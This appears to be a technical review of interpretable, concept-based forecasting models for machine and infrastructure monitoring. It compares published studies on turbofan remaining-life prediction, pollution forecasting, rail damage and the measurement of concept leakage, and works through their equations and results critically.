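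Getting labels is the other difficulty, because someone would have to open the machine at every time step to record its true degradation. De Felice and colleagues answer that language models can increasingly do the labelling, and that known relations between concepts or between time steps reduce the number of labels needed. *ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) uses a language model for labelling to forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing from named conditions such as calm wind. The language model wrote a short program for each condition, and these programs labelled all the data. This worked because the labels can be computed from the recorded weather and pollution. Bearing wear can't be labelled this way, because the rule that links it to temperature is what the monitoring model has to learn.

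*ConceptTS* also leaves the central claim about propagation untested. Its training loss has seven terms, none of which compares a concept carried forward in time with its later true value. The model estimates its concepts from scratch for each window.

### Exact equality and a tolerance

Taken literally, the alignment conditions rule out almost every real model. If a deterministic model computes 15.001 degree-hours and the true total is 15, the probability that the two are equal is zero, just as it would be if the model were off by a thousand degree-hours.

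Exact equality may not be desirable. Jiang and colleagues trained their model on yes-or-no labels, but its concept values are probabilities between 0 and 1. When they replaced these values with the true labels, the average forecast error rose from 15.4 to 23.3 micrograms per cubic metre. They conclude that the intermediate values record degrees of a condition, such as "somewhat cold", which a yes-or-no label discards. The decoder had also not been trained on concept values of exactly 0 or 1, so retraining it on them might reduce the added error. Either way, the concept was too coarse for the forecast, and an engineer would do better to choose a graded concept, such as degrees above the limit, than to force the model's values to 0 or 1.

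A workable definition needs a tolerance. The following version is this text's own and does not come from De Felice and colleagues. For a concept measured on a numerical scale, and for every number of steps k up to the forecast horizon,

P(|zₜ₊ₖ − Dₜ₊ₖ| ≤ ε | x₀, …, xₜ) ≥ 1 − δ

Given the readings so far, the propagated value must lie within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Past readings no longer have to determine future values, because the probability now covers temperatures that haven't occurred yet. The condition applies over the whole horizon, so small errors that add up to a large one violate it.

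The engineer can choose ε based on the maintenance decision. Suppose she inspects the machine when the predicted failure probability reaches 20 per cent. At the true exposure of 15 degree-hours, the invented decoder gives 17 per cent, so she would leave the machine running. The prediction would reach 20 per cent only at an exposure of about 17.1, so an error of 2 degree-hours would not change her decision. With the actual error of 5, she inspects a machine that her rule would leave running if the model had the correct exposure. The margin is different for other machines and exposures, so she would set ε for the cases close to a decision.

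The value of δ is harder to verify. Each machine's history continues in only one way, so the engineer has to estimate the probability as a share of many test cases. A model that stays within ε in 95 per cent of cases overall might still fail in every heatwave, so she would need to estimate the share separately for each operating condition that matters to her.

### What the records leave out

Suppose a plant fits a temperature sensor to each of two machines on the same day. One is new, and the other has already accumulated 400 degree-hours of exposure. Their readings from then on are identical and add 15 degree-hours. The true totals are 15 and 415, but any function of the readings gives the same value for both machines. De Felice and colleagues require a concept to be a function of the recorded data, so under their definition lifetime exposure isn't an admissible concept for these machines.

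The engineer could redefine the concept as exposure since the sensor was fitted. A model can match that exactly, but the redefined concept no longer tracks wear, which depends on all the heat the part has received. She could also enter an estimate of the earlier exposure from the operating log, since De Felice and colleagues allow inputs besides the sensor series. Her estimate will be uncertain, so the tolerance version would apply instead of the strict one. The tolerance version would also apply to degradation, even with a complete temperature record, because load, lubrication and manufacturing differences affect it too.

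### Wear and replacement

De Felice and colleagues assume that the sensor readings come from a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Readings from a machine that is wearing out usually violate this assumption, for example because a damaged bearing runs hotter. Accumulated exposure isn't stationary even when the temperatures are, because it grows over time. If the average excess over the limit is 3.75 degrees, as in the four readings, the expected total is 375 degree-hours after 100 hours and 750 after 200.

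The alignment conditions don't depend on stationarity, because they compare two numbers at each moment. But past agreement between the numbers doesn't guarantee that they will agree later. If the training records stop at 500 degree-hours, g and f have not been tested with the propagation loss at 900. Complete run-to-failure records reduce this problem because they cover the later stages of wear on other machines, but such records are scarce.

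Replacing a part causes a different problem. When a crew fits a new bearing, the exposure of the bearing in the machine drops to zero, and a model built so that exposure never falls can't follow. The constraint was correct for each bearing, but the name "bearing exposure" now refers to another object. De Felice and colleagues assume that the meaning of a concept stays constant over time, and mention relaxing this only as a direction for research. In this case the repair is simple. If rₜ is 1 when the work order records a replacement and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes

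sₜ₊₁ = (1 − rₜ)·sₜ + heat above the limit in the next hour

The expert then accepts any mechanism in which exposure falls only after a recorded replacement. This rule depends on the crew filing the work order. A repair that only partly restores a component would need a number between 0 and 1.

### When state and concept differ in form

So far the state and the concept have had the same form, so one could equal the other. When their forms differ, De Felice and colleagues allow a translation function τ, and alignment then means τ(zₜ) = Dₜ. This is harmless if τ converts Fahrenheit-hours into Celsius-hours. But if the state only stores the last four readings, a τ that adds up the degrees above 90 still returns exactly 15, and the model counts as aligned even though it never computed an exposure.

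In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind about causal abstraction, a method for deciding whether a neural network implements a given algorithm. An analyst replaces part of the network's internal state with its value from another input, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that if the function translating between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random, untrained weights achieved a 100 per cent match on a task that requires identifying who receives something in a sentence.

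*Parasite Features* (2026) finds that allowing only simple translations, such as linear ones, isn't enough, because linear maps can also combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the concept. More flexible maps raise the risk. One made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

These results come from searching for concepts in networks that weren't trained to represent them. They matter less for the monitoring model, whose designer reserves an entry of the latent state for exposure in advance and trains it against labels. Engineers who need a translation function should settle on it before the test and be able to explain it in a sentence, as they could a change of units.

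### Forecasts that bypass the concepts

A model can satisfy all these alignment conditions and still base its forecast on information outside its concepts. The concepts of overheating, exposure and degradation don't cover a bearing that is short of lubricant, so a model restricted to them may miss some failures. De Felice and colleagues suggest adding a residual path, which carries uninterpreted information from the readings to the forecast. The alignment conditions apply to the concepts and the relations between them, so they don't limit how much the forecast depends on this path.

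The first version of the paper describes residual paths as partly opaque, but also claims that they can restore a model's full expressive power "while preserving interpretability". The published version adds a warning about leakage through them. The results of Jiang and colleagues support the warning. With a light penalty on their side channel, the average error was 12.7 micrograms per cubic metre with the channel and 33.1 with the concepts alone. With a penalty a hundred times as heavy, the error was about 15.4 with or without the channel. Making the forecast depend on the named concepts therefore raised the error by about a fifth on this dataset.

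## Models that forecast through named concepts, and how well they work

De Felice and colleagues outlined their monitoring model but did not build it. Researchers have built and tested simpler models, most of which estimate every concept afresh from each window of readings. The results show how well a network can recognise a named condition and forecast from it, but not whether a concept keeps its meaning when a model carries it forward in time.

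### How a concept bottleneck computes a forecast

A concept bottleneck model forecasts in two stages. The first turns a window of sensor readings into one number per named concept, and the second computes the forecast from those numbers alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 to classify images. Forest and colleagues applied it to predicting remaining useful life (RUL), in what they describe as the first use of concept bottlenecks in prognostics. Their concepts are yes-or-no statements such as "the high-pressure turbine is degraded". Their model uses a convolutional network for the first stage and a linear formula for the second.

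Training adjusts both stages together to minimise, on average over all windows,

L = (y − ŷ)² − λ · Σⱼ [ cⱼ · ln ĉⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) · ln(1 − ĉⱼ) ]

Here y is the true RUL in hundreds of flights and ŷ is the forecast. The label cⱼ is 1 if component j is degraded and 0 if not, and ĉⱼ is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1. The weight λ was 0.1 throughout. A forecast that misses by 10 flights adds 0.01 to this loss, while an estimate of 0.6 for a degraded turbine adds 0.05, so errors in the component estimates have a substantial effect on training.

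Forest and colleagues tested two strict versions. The fuzzy version passes on the estimate ĉ unchanged, while the Boolean version first rounds it to 0 or 1. For example, an invented engine with one component might have a forecast of 60 − 45·ĉ flights. The fuzzy model forecasts 33 flights when ĉ is 0.6 and 19.5 when ĉ is 0.9, while the Boolean model can forecast only 60 or 15.

Concepts with only two values are not enough to predict how many flights an engine has left. The three test engines in DS02 lasted about 40 flights after their faults began. If a model has to give the same number for all 40, the best prediction is 20, which gives a root-mean-square error of 40/√12, or about 11.5 flights.

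### Hybrid and embedding variants

Two variants pass more information to the second stage. One, the hybrid model, adds unnamed numbers to the bottleneck, which the concept loss does not include. In the turbofan study, its bottleneck had four named numbers and 60 unnamed ones.

The concept embedding model, which Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces each concept's single number with a list of numbers. For every concept, the network computes two lists from the sensor window, c⁺ for "degraded" and c⁻ for "healthy", and a probability p that the component is degraded. It passes on the mixture

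p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

If each list contained one number, c⁺ might be 30 early in a turbine fault and 5 late in it, so the model could count down while p stayed close to 1. In the turbofan study, each list had 16 numbers, giving 64 for four concepts, the same total as in the hybrid model. During training, the model sometimes receives the true label in place of p, to prepare it for later corrections by a person.

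Forest and colleagues class the embedding model as interpretable and the hybrid model as partly interpretable. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because in the embedding model the concept's name describes only the probability p, and nothing restricts what the lists of numbers mixed using p contain. When the researchers plotted the mixtures, the true remaining useful life (RUL) varied smoothly across them, whether the component was degraded or healthy. The numbers labelled "healthy fan" therefore also held information about how long the engine would last.

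### The turbofan study

Forest and colleagues used two groups of simulated N-CMAPSS engines. The first combines four subsets, each with faults in a single component: the fan, the high-pressure compressor, the high-pressure turbine or the low-pressure turbine. The second has one subset for each turbine, plus one in which both turbines deteriorate together. In every subset, the researchers trained the models on engines 1 to 6 and tested them on engines 7 to 10. The low-pressure compressor has no concept because no subset contains a fault in it alone.

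Two networks without a bottleneck served as baselines. The plain network forecasts only the RUL. The multi-task network also identifies the degraded components in a second output, but it doesn't use that output to forecast the RUL.

| Model | RUL error, single faults | RUL error, with combined faults | Concept accuracy, single faults | Concept accuracy, with combined faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
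| Plain network | 6.79 | 6.41 | – | – |
| Multi-task network | 6.27 | 6.23 | 96.0% | 85.1% |
| Boolean bottleneck | 12.50 | 11.20 | 95.7% | 78.0% |
| Fuzzy bottleneck | 8.08 | 8.13 | 92.8% | 83.1% |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 6.65 | 6.46 | 92.9% | 85.3% |
| Embedding model | 6.15 | 6.37 | 96.2% | 83.8% |

The RUL errors are root-mean-square errors in flights. The target stays constant until the abnormal decline begins and then falls by one per flight.

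The embedding model had the lowest error on single faults, 0.64 flights below the plain network, but the multi-task network achieved 0.52 of that improvement without any bottleneck. The gain seems to come mostly from training on component labels, regardless of how the forecast is computed. In the second group, which added combined faults, the multi-task network was the most accurate.

The ranking is also somewhat uncertain. The embedding model beat the plain network on 9 of the 16 single-fault test engines and the multi-task network on 10. Its error ranged from under 3 flights on one engine to over 12 on another, and the published averages don't include a spread over repeated training runs. These results show only that the embedding model was about as accurate as an ordinary network on these engines.

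### How well the models named the faulty component

The embedding model's accuracy fell from 96 per cent in the first group to 84 per cent in the second, partly because the second group is a harder test. In the first group, each component is healthy in three of the four single-fault subsets and during the early life of the engines in the fourth. If a component counts as degraded for half the life of the engines that have its fault, it is degraded in one window out of eight, so a baseline that always called every component healthy would be right 87.5 per cent of the time. In the second group, each turbine has a fault in two subsets out of three, and the same baseline would score 67 per cent. The embedding model also got worse relative to this baseline, making about 30 per cent as many mistakes in the first group and about half as many in the second.

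With single faults, most errors occurred near the start of degradation, when a slightly worn component is hard to tell from a healthy one. With combined faults, the models usually detected only one of the two faulty turbines. Forest and colleagues show an engine in which both turbines had passed the threshold, but only the concept for the low-pressure turbine rose, because its wear was more severe. The training data included engines with combined faults, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain these errors. On the same half-life assumption, detecting only one turbine in every combined-fault window would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points, which is roughly half of the embedding model's errors. Many of the rest came from confusing the two turbines, whose faults affect the sensor readings in similar ways.

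The study also reports a "concept alignment score", which measures whether the model's internal numbers group together windows with the same concept label. The score doesn't compare any value with a physical quantity, so it isn't alignment in De Felice and colleagues' sense. On the group with combined faults, the plain network scored 63, even though it was never given concept labels. The fuzzy bottleneck scored 61 and the Boolean one 54, so this score alone isn't a good basis for choosing a model.

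### Correcting a concept by hand

Forest and colleagues also tested whether correcting a concept by hand improves the forecast. Under their rule, an operator inspects a component when its average estimate exceeds 0.5 during a flight. If the component is degraded, the operator sets its concept to 1 for that flight and all later ones, because a worn component doesn't recover by itself. The experiment used the dataset's labels instead of actual inspections.

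| Model | RUL error before | RUL error after |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean bottleneck | 12.50 | 13.59 |
| Fuzzy bottleneck | 8.08 | 10.87 |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| Embedding model | 6.15 | 5.96 |

Correcting the concepts to their true values made the strict models' forecasts worse, and Forest and colleagues conclude that these models are unsuitable for forecasting RUL with so few concepts. The invented engine suggests why. Suppose the fuzzy model estimates the concept at 0.6 and correctly forecasts 33 remaining flights. When the operator confirms the damage and sets the concept to 1, the forecast drops to 15, because the model has lost the intermediate value that showed how far the damage had progressed. The same probably happens in the Boolean model, since the researchers average its forecasts over each flight. If the concept is on in 60 per cent of the windows, the average is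 again 33 flights until the operator fixes the concept at 1. The embedding model doesn't have this problem, because c⁺ can still track the remaining flights after p reaches 1.

The benefit for the embedding model was 0.19 flights, which is small given the work of inspecting an engine. A score that penalises late warnings more than early ones improved by 8 per cent. Setting a concept to 1 generally lowers the forecast, and the improvement came mainly from flights where the forecast had been too high. Subtracting a few flights from every forecast in that phase might have worked just as well, and would have been a useful comparison.

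The rule also can't fix the main weakness in naming faults. Operators inspect only components that the model has already flagged, so if it misses a faulty turbine because another is in worse condition, they never inspect the missed one. Forest and colleagues tested the rule only on engines with single faults.

### Transformers trained to resemble chosen concepts

Forest and colleagues took their labels from a simulator. Researchers without a simulator can choose concepts that a program can compute. Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) did this in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* with Autoformer, a transformer for long-range forecasting. They reserved one part of a layer for the hour of the day and another for the output of an autoregressive model, which forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of past values. They left a third part free to learn anything and removed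 the connection that normally lets information skip the layer.

Training does not force the reserved parts to equal the concepts, only to resemble them. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · forecast error + α · (1 − average similarity)

with α = 0.3. To measure similarity, the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA). It records how similar every pair of examples is according to the layer, does the same according to the concept, and compares the two sets of results on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, where each side is a single number and the comparison is linear, CKA is the squared correlation. A state entry equal to minus twice the accumulated heat exposure would therefore score a perfect 1. The information would be present, but an engineer who read the entry as degree-hours would be badly wrong.

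On electricity consumption data, similarity to the hour of the day was 0.99 when the reserved parts were attention heads and 0.77 when they were slices of a feed-forward layer, a simpler part of the transformer. Similarity to the autoregressive model was about 0.6 in both versions. The researchers then shifted the timestamps by up to 23 hours and tried to repair the forecast by replacing only the part reserved for time. This brought the error almost back to normal for every shift in the feed-forward version, but it made forecasts worse for small shifts in the attention version, even though that version had the higher similarity to the hour.

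The repair used the values that the model computes from the correct timestamps. An operator who had the correct timestamps could enter them at the start, so the experiment shows that a concept can be located and edited, but not that editing it is useful in practice.

The two concepts are the hour of the day and the forecast of a simple autoregressive model, so neither describes the condition of a machine. That model beat the transformers with bottlenecks on four of the six datasets. One of the four, ETT, is the closest to industrial monitoring because it contains loads and oil temperatures from electrical transformers. On ETT, the autoregressive model had a mean squared error of 0.034, compared with 0.174 for the better transformer with a bottleneck.

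### Concepts written by a language model

Jiang and colleagues used a language model both to propose the concepts and to write the programs that label them. The prompt contained statistics of the training data, such as typical combinations of weather and pollution, and the language model returned conditions such as "cold", "humid" and "calm". The researchers then discarded conditions that were almost always or almost never true.

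Their forecaster is an embedding model, except that the two lists of numbers for each concept are the same for every window, so only the probability p can carry information about the current readings. Unlike the turbofan model, it therefore cannot store RUL in its lists. The concepts also carry less information, which is why Jiang and colleagues added the penalised side channel.

These concepts are physical conditions of the air in Beijing, not of a machine, and the researchers could check them against recorded weather. They scored each concept by the probability that a window in which the condition holds receives a higher estimate than one in which it doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Concepts about levels did very well, with 1.00 for "cold" and 0.99 or more for "dry". Many concepts about change did poorly, including "warming" over the forecast period at 0.60 and "pressure rising" at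 0.67.

This pattern is discouraging for equipment monitoring, because detecting wear depends on detecting change. Jiang and colleagues blame the labels, which their programs compute from summary statistics, such as averages and slopes, that don't capture the shape of a curve. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure produced the label "fine particles rising" for the past readings, and the model scored 0.99 on that label.

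To test whether the forecast depends on the concepts, the researchers set every concept to the opposite of its true label. The average error rose from 15.4 to 99.7 micrograms per cubic metre. When they set the concepts at random, the error was 60.8. The forecast does use the concept values, though part of the increase in error may come from impossible combinations. For example, reversing the labels for a mild day marks the weather as both hot and cold.

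In all these tests, the model received the actual weather and the actual levels of other pollutants for the hours it was forecasting. One of those pollutants, PM10, includes the fine particles that the model had to predict. When Jiang and colleagues withheld this future information, the average error at the same station rose from 12.7 to 55.6. The errors of the uninterpretable models rose similarly, so the concept model stayed competitive. The larger figure is the fairer guide to forecasting, because a plant doesn't know next week's temperatures.

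### Signal statistics tied together by equations

*Signals, Concepts, and Laws* (Ma, Gao and Tran, 2025) proposes DORIC, a model that passes every forecast through five statistics: the recent average, the latest change ("velocity"), the latest value times the latest change ("power"), the size of a regular oscillation, and the spread around the average. A program can compute these for any series, so DORIC needs neither experts nor a language model.

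The formulas don't always match the names. In the temperature example, the last two readings were 100 and 88 °C, so the velocity is −12 and the "power" is 88 × (−12) = −1,056. Converting the readings to kelvin changes the power to about −4,334, although the machine hasn't changed. The paper's introduction also lists "exogenous pressure" among the five concepts, but the formulas include no outside influence. An engineer can check each statistic against the signal, which she can't do with an ordinary latent state, but none of them measures overheating or wear.

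Ma and colleagues then add a loss that penalises violations of what they call physical identities. Two of these identities, with v for the current velocity, v′ for the previous one and c₃ for the power, are

c₃ = y · v

v − v′ = c₃ / y

They compare the second identity to Newton's law of motion. Substituting the first into the second gives v − v′ = v, so v′ = 0, and only a series that never changes can satisfy both. Another identity requires the change in the recent average to equal the velocity. But with readings of 85, 95, 100 and 88 °C, a three-hour average rises by 1 degree while the velocity is −12.

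Training minimizes these penalties together with the forecast error, so the model doesn't become constant. The penalties probably smooth the forecasts. That would fit the paper's observations that the model's humidity forecasts covered a narrower range than the real values and that its forecasts of extreme spikes in electricity use were conservative. Smoothing can improve accuracy, and removing the penalties raised the average squared error from 0.328 to 0.547. But an engineer monitoring a part that wears only above 90 °C needs the forecast to show the peaks.

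DORIC had lower errors than most of the transformers in the comparison. On the transformer oil data its error was 0.111, lower than the 0.174 of van Sprang and colleagues but still much higher than the autoregressive model's. On the weather data, DORIC scored 0.007 and the autoregressive model 0.006, while no other model did better than 0.147. Ma and colleagues describe their input as a single series, but the weather dataset has 21 variables, so these scores may not all be for the same task.

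### Inferring hidden damage in rails and a bridge

*Uncovering Hidden Degeneration* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets from real structures. One contains monthly data from 581 km of a freight railway in China between 2018 and 2025. The other contains 15 months of vibration and strain readings from KW51, a railway bridge in Belgium, taken before, during and after a retrofit.

Their central concept is hidden damage, written as the intact fraction x of the material, which is 1 when undamaged and 0 at complete failure. Unlike the bottleneck models, this one carries its named state forward in time:

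1. A transformer estimates the current x from recent readings.
2. The model draws many possible values of x, with a spread that reflects the uncertainty.
3. A damage equation moves each value forward to the end of the forecast period.
4. The share of values that fall below a safety limit becomes the probability of failure.

The model also converts x into expected track measurements, and training penalises differences from the real ones. The damage equation has the form

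dx/dt = −α · xⁿ · stress · environment

Stress combines the load with the geometry of the track, and the environment factor rises with temperature, humidity and rain. Training adjusts the constants, starting from values the researchers consider plausible.

Because the terms have names, an engineer can question them. Li and colleagues write that damage accelerates once it has begun. Under constant conditions, however, damage slows in the printed formula, because xⁿ shrinks as x does. With n = 2, their starting value, x takes twice as long to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 as from 1 to 0.5. Damage could still accelerate if the track geometry deteriorated and the stress rose. In the temperature term, if the activation energy is in joules per mole, as its size suggests, its starting value makes damage grow 5.7 times as fast at 20 °C as at 10 °C, which a track engineer might well reject.

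On the railway, 82 per cent of the model's alarms were correct, and it found 66 per cent of the defects. Its F1 score, which balances these two rates, was 70.2, compared with 67.8 for the best competing model. (The two rates imply an F1 score of about 73, so Li and colleagues presumably averaged in some other way.) Without the damage equation, the model's F1 score fell to 65.4. On the bridge, the model's F1 score was 86.3, compared with 84.0 for the best competing model.

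So the equation helped to predict recorded defects, but the study doesn't compare x with crack length or any other measurement to test whether it corresponds to damage in the steel. Li and colleagues concede that the readings may not determine the damage uniquely. They report a "consistency gap", the mismatch after the model converts readings to damage and back, which grew more slowly than in rival models as readings became sparser. However, a model could do well on this measure with damage values on the wrong scale, provided it used the same scale in both directions. Inspectors can measure cracks in rails, so a direct comparison seems feasible for at least some track segments.

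### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Forest and colleagues found that using concepts reduced accuracy little or not at all in the hybrid and embedding models, whose bottlenecks contain dozens of numbers with no restriction on their meaning. But when the forecast could use only the named yes-or-no concepts, the error was higher than the plain network's, by 19 per cent in the fuzzy version and 84 per cent in the Boolean one. Jiang and colleagues found that the error rose by about a fifth when they forced the forecast through the concepts.

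Jiang and colleagues also describe how an earlier design, ProtoTS, avoided the loss of accuracy on their data. ProtoTS matches each window to typical forecast curves and shows the user how strongly each curve applies. With 12 curves, the average weights all stayed close to one twelfth, so they revealed almost nothing about the window. Most of the forecast came from a separate multiplier that the user doesn't see. When the researchers pushed the weights to differ, accuracy dropped noticeably. They were testing a competitor's model on a single dataset, but their finding is a reason not to judge a model only by its error and what it shows the user.

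An autoregressive model, the simplest and most transparent of those tested, performed best on the transformer oil data. This doesn't rule out a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because only the model's structure is transparent. Its weights on past temperatures don't identify a component or a cause.

Yan and colleagues instead forecast the RUL and the failure mode together, without computing one from the other. They require successive forecasts to agree. The expected RUL now must equal one cycle plus the expected RUL at the next step, and the failure-mode probabilities must be consistent in the same way. This lets the model learn from fragments of records that end before a failure. On simulated data, the method improved both forecasts compared with ordinary training of the same network, especially when complete records were scarce. However, an engineer can't correct the predicted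 failure mode and have the RUL recomputed.

A strict bottleneck might lose less accuracy if its concepts were graded instead of yes-or-no. N-CMAPSS contains the wear level of every component, and a model could use those levels to predict remaining life without any unnamed numbers. It would also need the rate of decline as a concept, because the simulator gives engines with equal wear different rates. Forest and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because a workshop can supply them after a failure. With graded labels, much of the work of making a strict model accurate would fall to whoever has to collect them.

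## When a concept carries information its name does not cover

A concept value can be wrong from the day an operator installs the model, even if the equipment and its operating conditions match the training data. One cause is leakage, where the value carries information about the outcome that its name does not cover. Training rewards accurate forecasts as well as accurate concepts, so if the named concepts don't account for every failure, a model can improve its forecasts by storing the missing information in the value of a concept that doesn't describe it.

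### A fan value that followed turbine wear

Forest and colleagues found an example when they reduced the number of concepts in their turbofan models. The training data still included engines with worn fans, compressors and turbines, but in the most extreme version the models received concept labels only for the fan. They then looked at a test engine with a degrading low-pressure turbine and no fan fault.

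The fan value should have stayed at 0. In the fuzzy model, which passes on a number between 0 and 1, it rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 as the turbine wore out. This improved the forecast, although the fan's true state gave no reason to change it. The leakage also gave the model a high score for detecting faults, because the scoring counts a rising concept value as a sign of a fault even when it belongs to the wrong concept.

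### Why training rewards the wrong value

For a healthy fan, the concept penalty in these models' loss is −0.1 · ln(1 − ĉ), where ĉ is the fan value. The penalty is 0.01 when ĉ is 0.1 and 0.07 when ĉ is 0.5, but it grows without limit as ĉ approaches 1. By comparison, the squared error of a forecast that is 40 flights too high adds 0.16 to the loss.

An invented model forecasts that an engine has 40 − 50·ĉ flights left, where ĉ is the fan value. The engine's turbine will fail in 40 flights. The table shows the fan value that gives the lowest total loss as the failure approaches.

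| Flights left | Fan value with the lowest loss | Forecast | Loss at that value | Loss if the fan value stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 40 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 32 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 24 | 0.058 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 18 | 0.090 | 0.160 |

In the last 30 flights, the correct fan value of 0 no longer gives the lowest training loss. The value that does rises almost linearly and stays below 0.5, much as in the experiment. Forest and colleagues explain that the model can keep the fan value low enough not to worsen the concept loss. In this example the concept loss does increase, but the forecast error falls by more.

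The result depends on the weight of the concept penalty. If the weight were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the best fan value would stay at 0 until the engine failed, and the model would still forecast 40 flights at that point. Training could offset a heavier penalty by making the forecast depend more steeply on the fan value, so smaller values would be enough. But engines with real fan faults have values near 1, and a steeper formula would give them forecasts far below zero.

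Leakage did not occur in the Boolean model. After rounding, a fan value of 0.3 has the same effect as 0, so raising it that far doesn't improve the forecast. The fan concept stayed off and the forecast stayed constant. But a Boolean model could still leak by switching the fan concept on for the last 20 of the 40 flights as a sign that failure is near. This would lower the average squared error by 0.01, but with a concept weight of 0.1 the penalty would be at least 0.035. At a weight below about 0.03, the reduction in error would outweigh the penalty. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that earlier researchers did find leakage through yes-or-no concepts, though it was weaker.

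The hybrid and embedding models forecast accurately without giving a false fan value. With only one concept, the hybrid model stored the information about remaining life in the 15 unnamed numbers in its bottleneck. The embedding model stored it in the list of numbers for "healthy fan". Forest and colleagues describe both models as accurate without leakage. That is true of the fan value on the engineer's screen, but other researchers also count the extra information in the embedding model's lists as leakage.

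### Task leakage and leakage between concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage in terms of mutual information. The mutual information of a and b is

I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a)

where H(b) is the uncertainty about b, in bits, and H(b | a) is the uncertainty that remains once a is known. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. Write c for a true concept, ĉ for the model's value and y for the outcome. Task leakage is present in concept i if

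I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

so that the model's value tells more about the outcome than the true concept does. Leakage between concepts is present if

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

so that the value for concept i tells more about concept j than the true concept i does. Some overlap between concepts is normal. If fans and turbines tend to wear together, a correct fan value also says something about the turbine, and only the excess counts as leakage.

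Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which the outcome is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is true. In engine terms, suppose an engine fails early if its fan or turbine is worn, and each is worn in half of all engines, independently of the other.

| Fan | Turbine | Fails early | True fan concept | Leaking fan value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | healthy | no | 0 | 0 |
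| healthy | worn | yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| worn | healthy | yes | 1 | 1 |
| worn | worn | yes | 1 | 1 |

The uncertainty about early failure is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true state of the fan removes 0.31 bits, while the leaking value removes all 0.81, so task leakage is 0.5 bits. The leaking value also provides 0.5 bits about the turbine, while the true fan concept provides none. Yet an engineer who rounds the leaking value at 0.5 gets the correct state of the fan for every engine. High concept accuracy is therefore not evidence against leakage.

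Parisini and colleagues trained models on this task with different weights on the concept labels. The lower the weight, the more the first concept's values reflected the other concept and the outcome. At a weight of 0.01, the values were distributed more like the outcome than like the concept.

They name four main causes of leakage: an incomplete set of concepts, too little weight on the concept labels, concept representations with too much capacity, and a final stage of the wrong form. The fan-only model clearly had an incomplete set of concepts. The form of the final stage could cause leakage in the turbofan models even if their set were complete. A simulated engine's life ends when the smallest of four safety margins runs out, and a linear formula can't compute the smallest of several numbers. Training might then distort the concept values to compensate.

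One weakness of these definitions for equipment monitoring is that a yes-or-no label contains less information than the concept's name suggests. If the turbine value rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as the turbine gets worse, the value contains more information about remaining life than the label "degraded" does. The formula counts that extra information as task leakage, though an engineer would call the value a better measurement of turbine wear. On N-CMAPSS, researchers could distinguish leakage from better measurement by comparing the values with the simulator's graded wear parameters instead of the labels.

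Second, comparing two totals can miss a case where a concept's value loses information it should carry and gains an equal amount that it should not. Suppose the fan value ignored the fan and copied the state of the turbine. In the example above, it would provide 0.31 bits about early failure, exactly as much as the true fan concept, so the test for task leakage would detect nothing. The test for leakage between concepts would detect a full bit, but only because the turbine has labels. If the value copied the state of an unlabelled component, neither test would detect the leakage.

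### Measuring leakage

If a model is more accurate than its concepts allow, it must be using other information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as this excess accuracy, measured against the best possible predictor with access to the true concepts. The definition is easy to apply in the fan test, because a healthy fan justifies only a constant forecast. Usually, though, nobody knows how accurate the best possible predictor would be.

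Makonnen and colleagues measure how much the model's values add once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the engine example, knowing the true state of the fan leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about early failure, and also knowing the leaking value leaves none, so the measure is 0.5 bits. The measure is also 0.5 bits for the fan value that copies the turbine, so it detects the exchange that the comparison of totals misses. The researchers estimate the measure by training one classifier to predict the outcome from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's values together, then taking the difference between their average log losses.

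The tests of the measure used artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts and 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all settings, but their quality depended on the classifier. Gradient-boosted trees were the most reliable, and random forests often gave negative estimates, even though the quantity cannot be negative. In most of the tests, the values attributed to the model came from a formula, not a trained model. In a preliminary experiment with trained models, also on artificial data, leakage decreased as the weight on the concept labels increased, which is consistent with the fan example.

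Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, start from the observation that concepts with little bearing on the outcome should predict it badly. They rank the k concepts from least to most correlated with the outcome. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on, they train one simple classifier on the true concepts and one on the model's values. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's, and the total score is

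LEAK = Σ max(gap, 0) / (k · Z)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score with true concepts. Suppose there are two concepts, and the F1 scores are 0.4 and 0.8 with the true concepts and 0.7 and 0.9 with the model's values. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2, and Z is 0.4, so LEAK is 0.5. In other words, the model's values closed half of the distance between the true concepts' performance and a perfect score.

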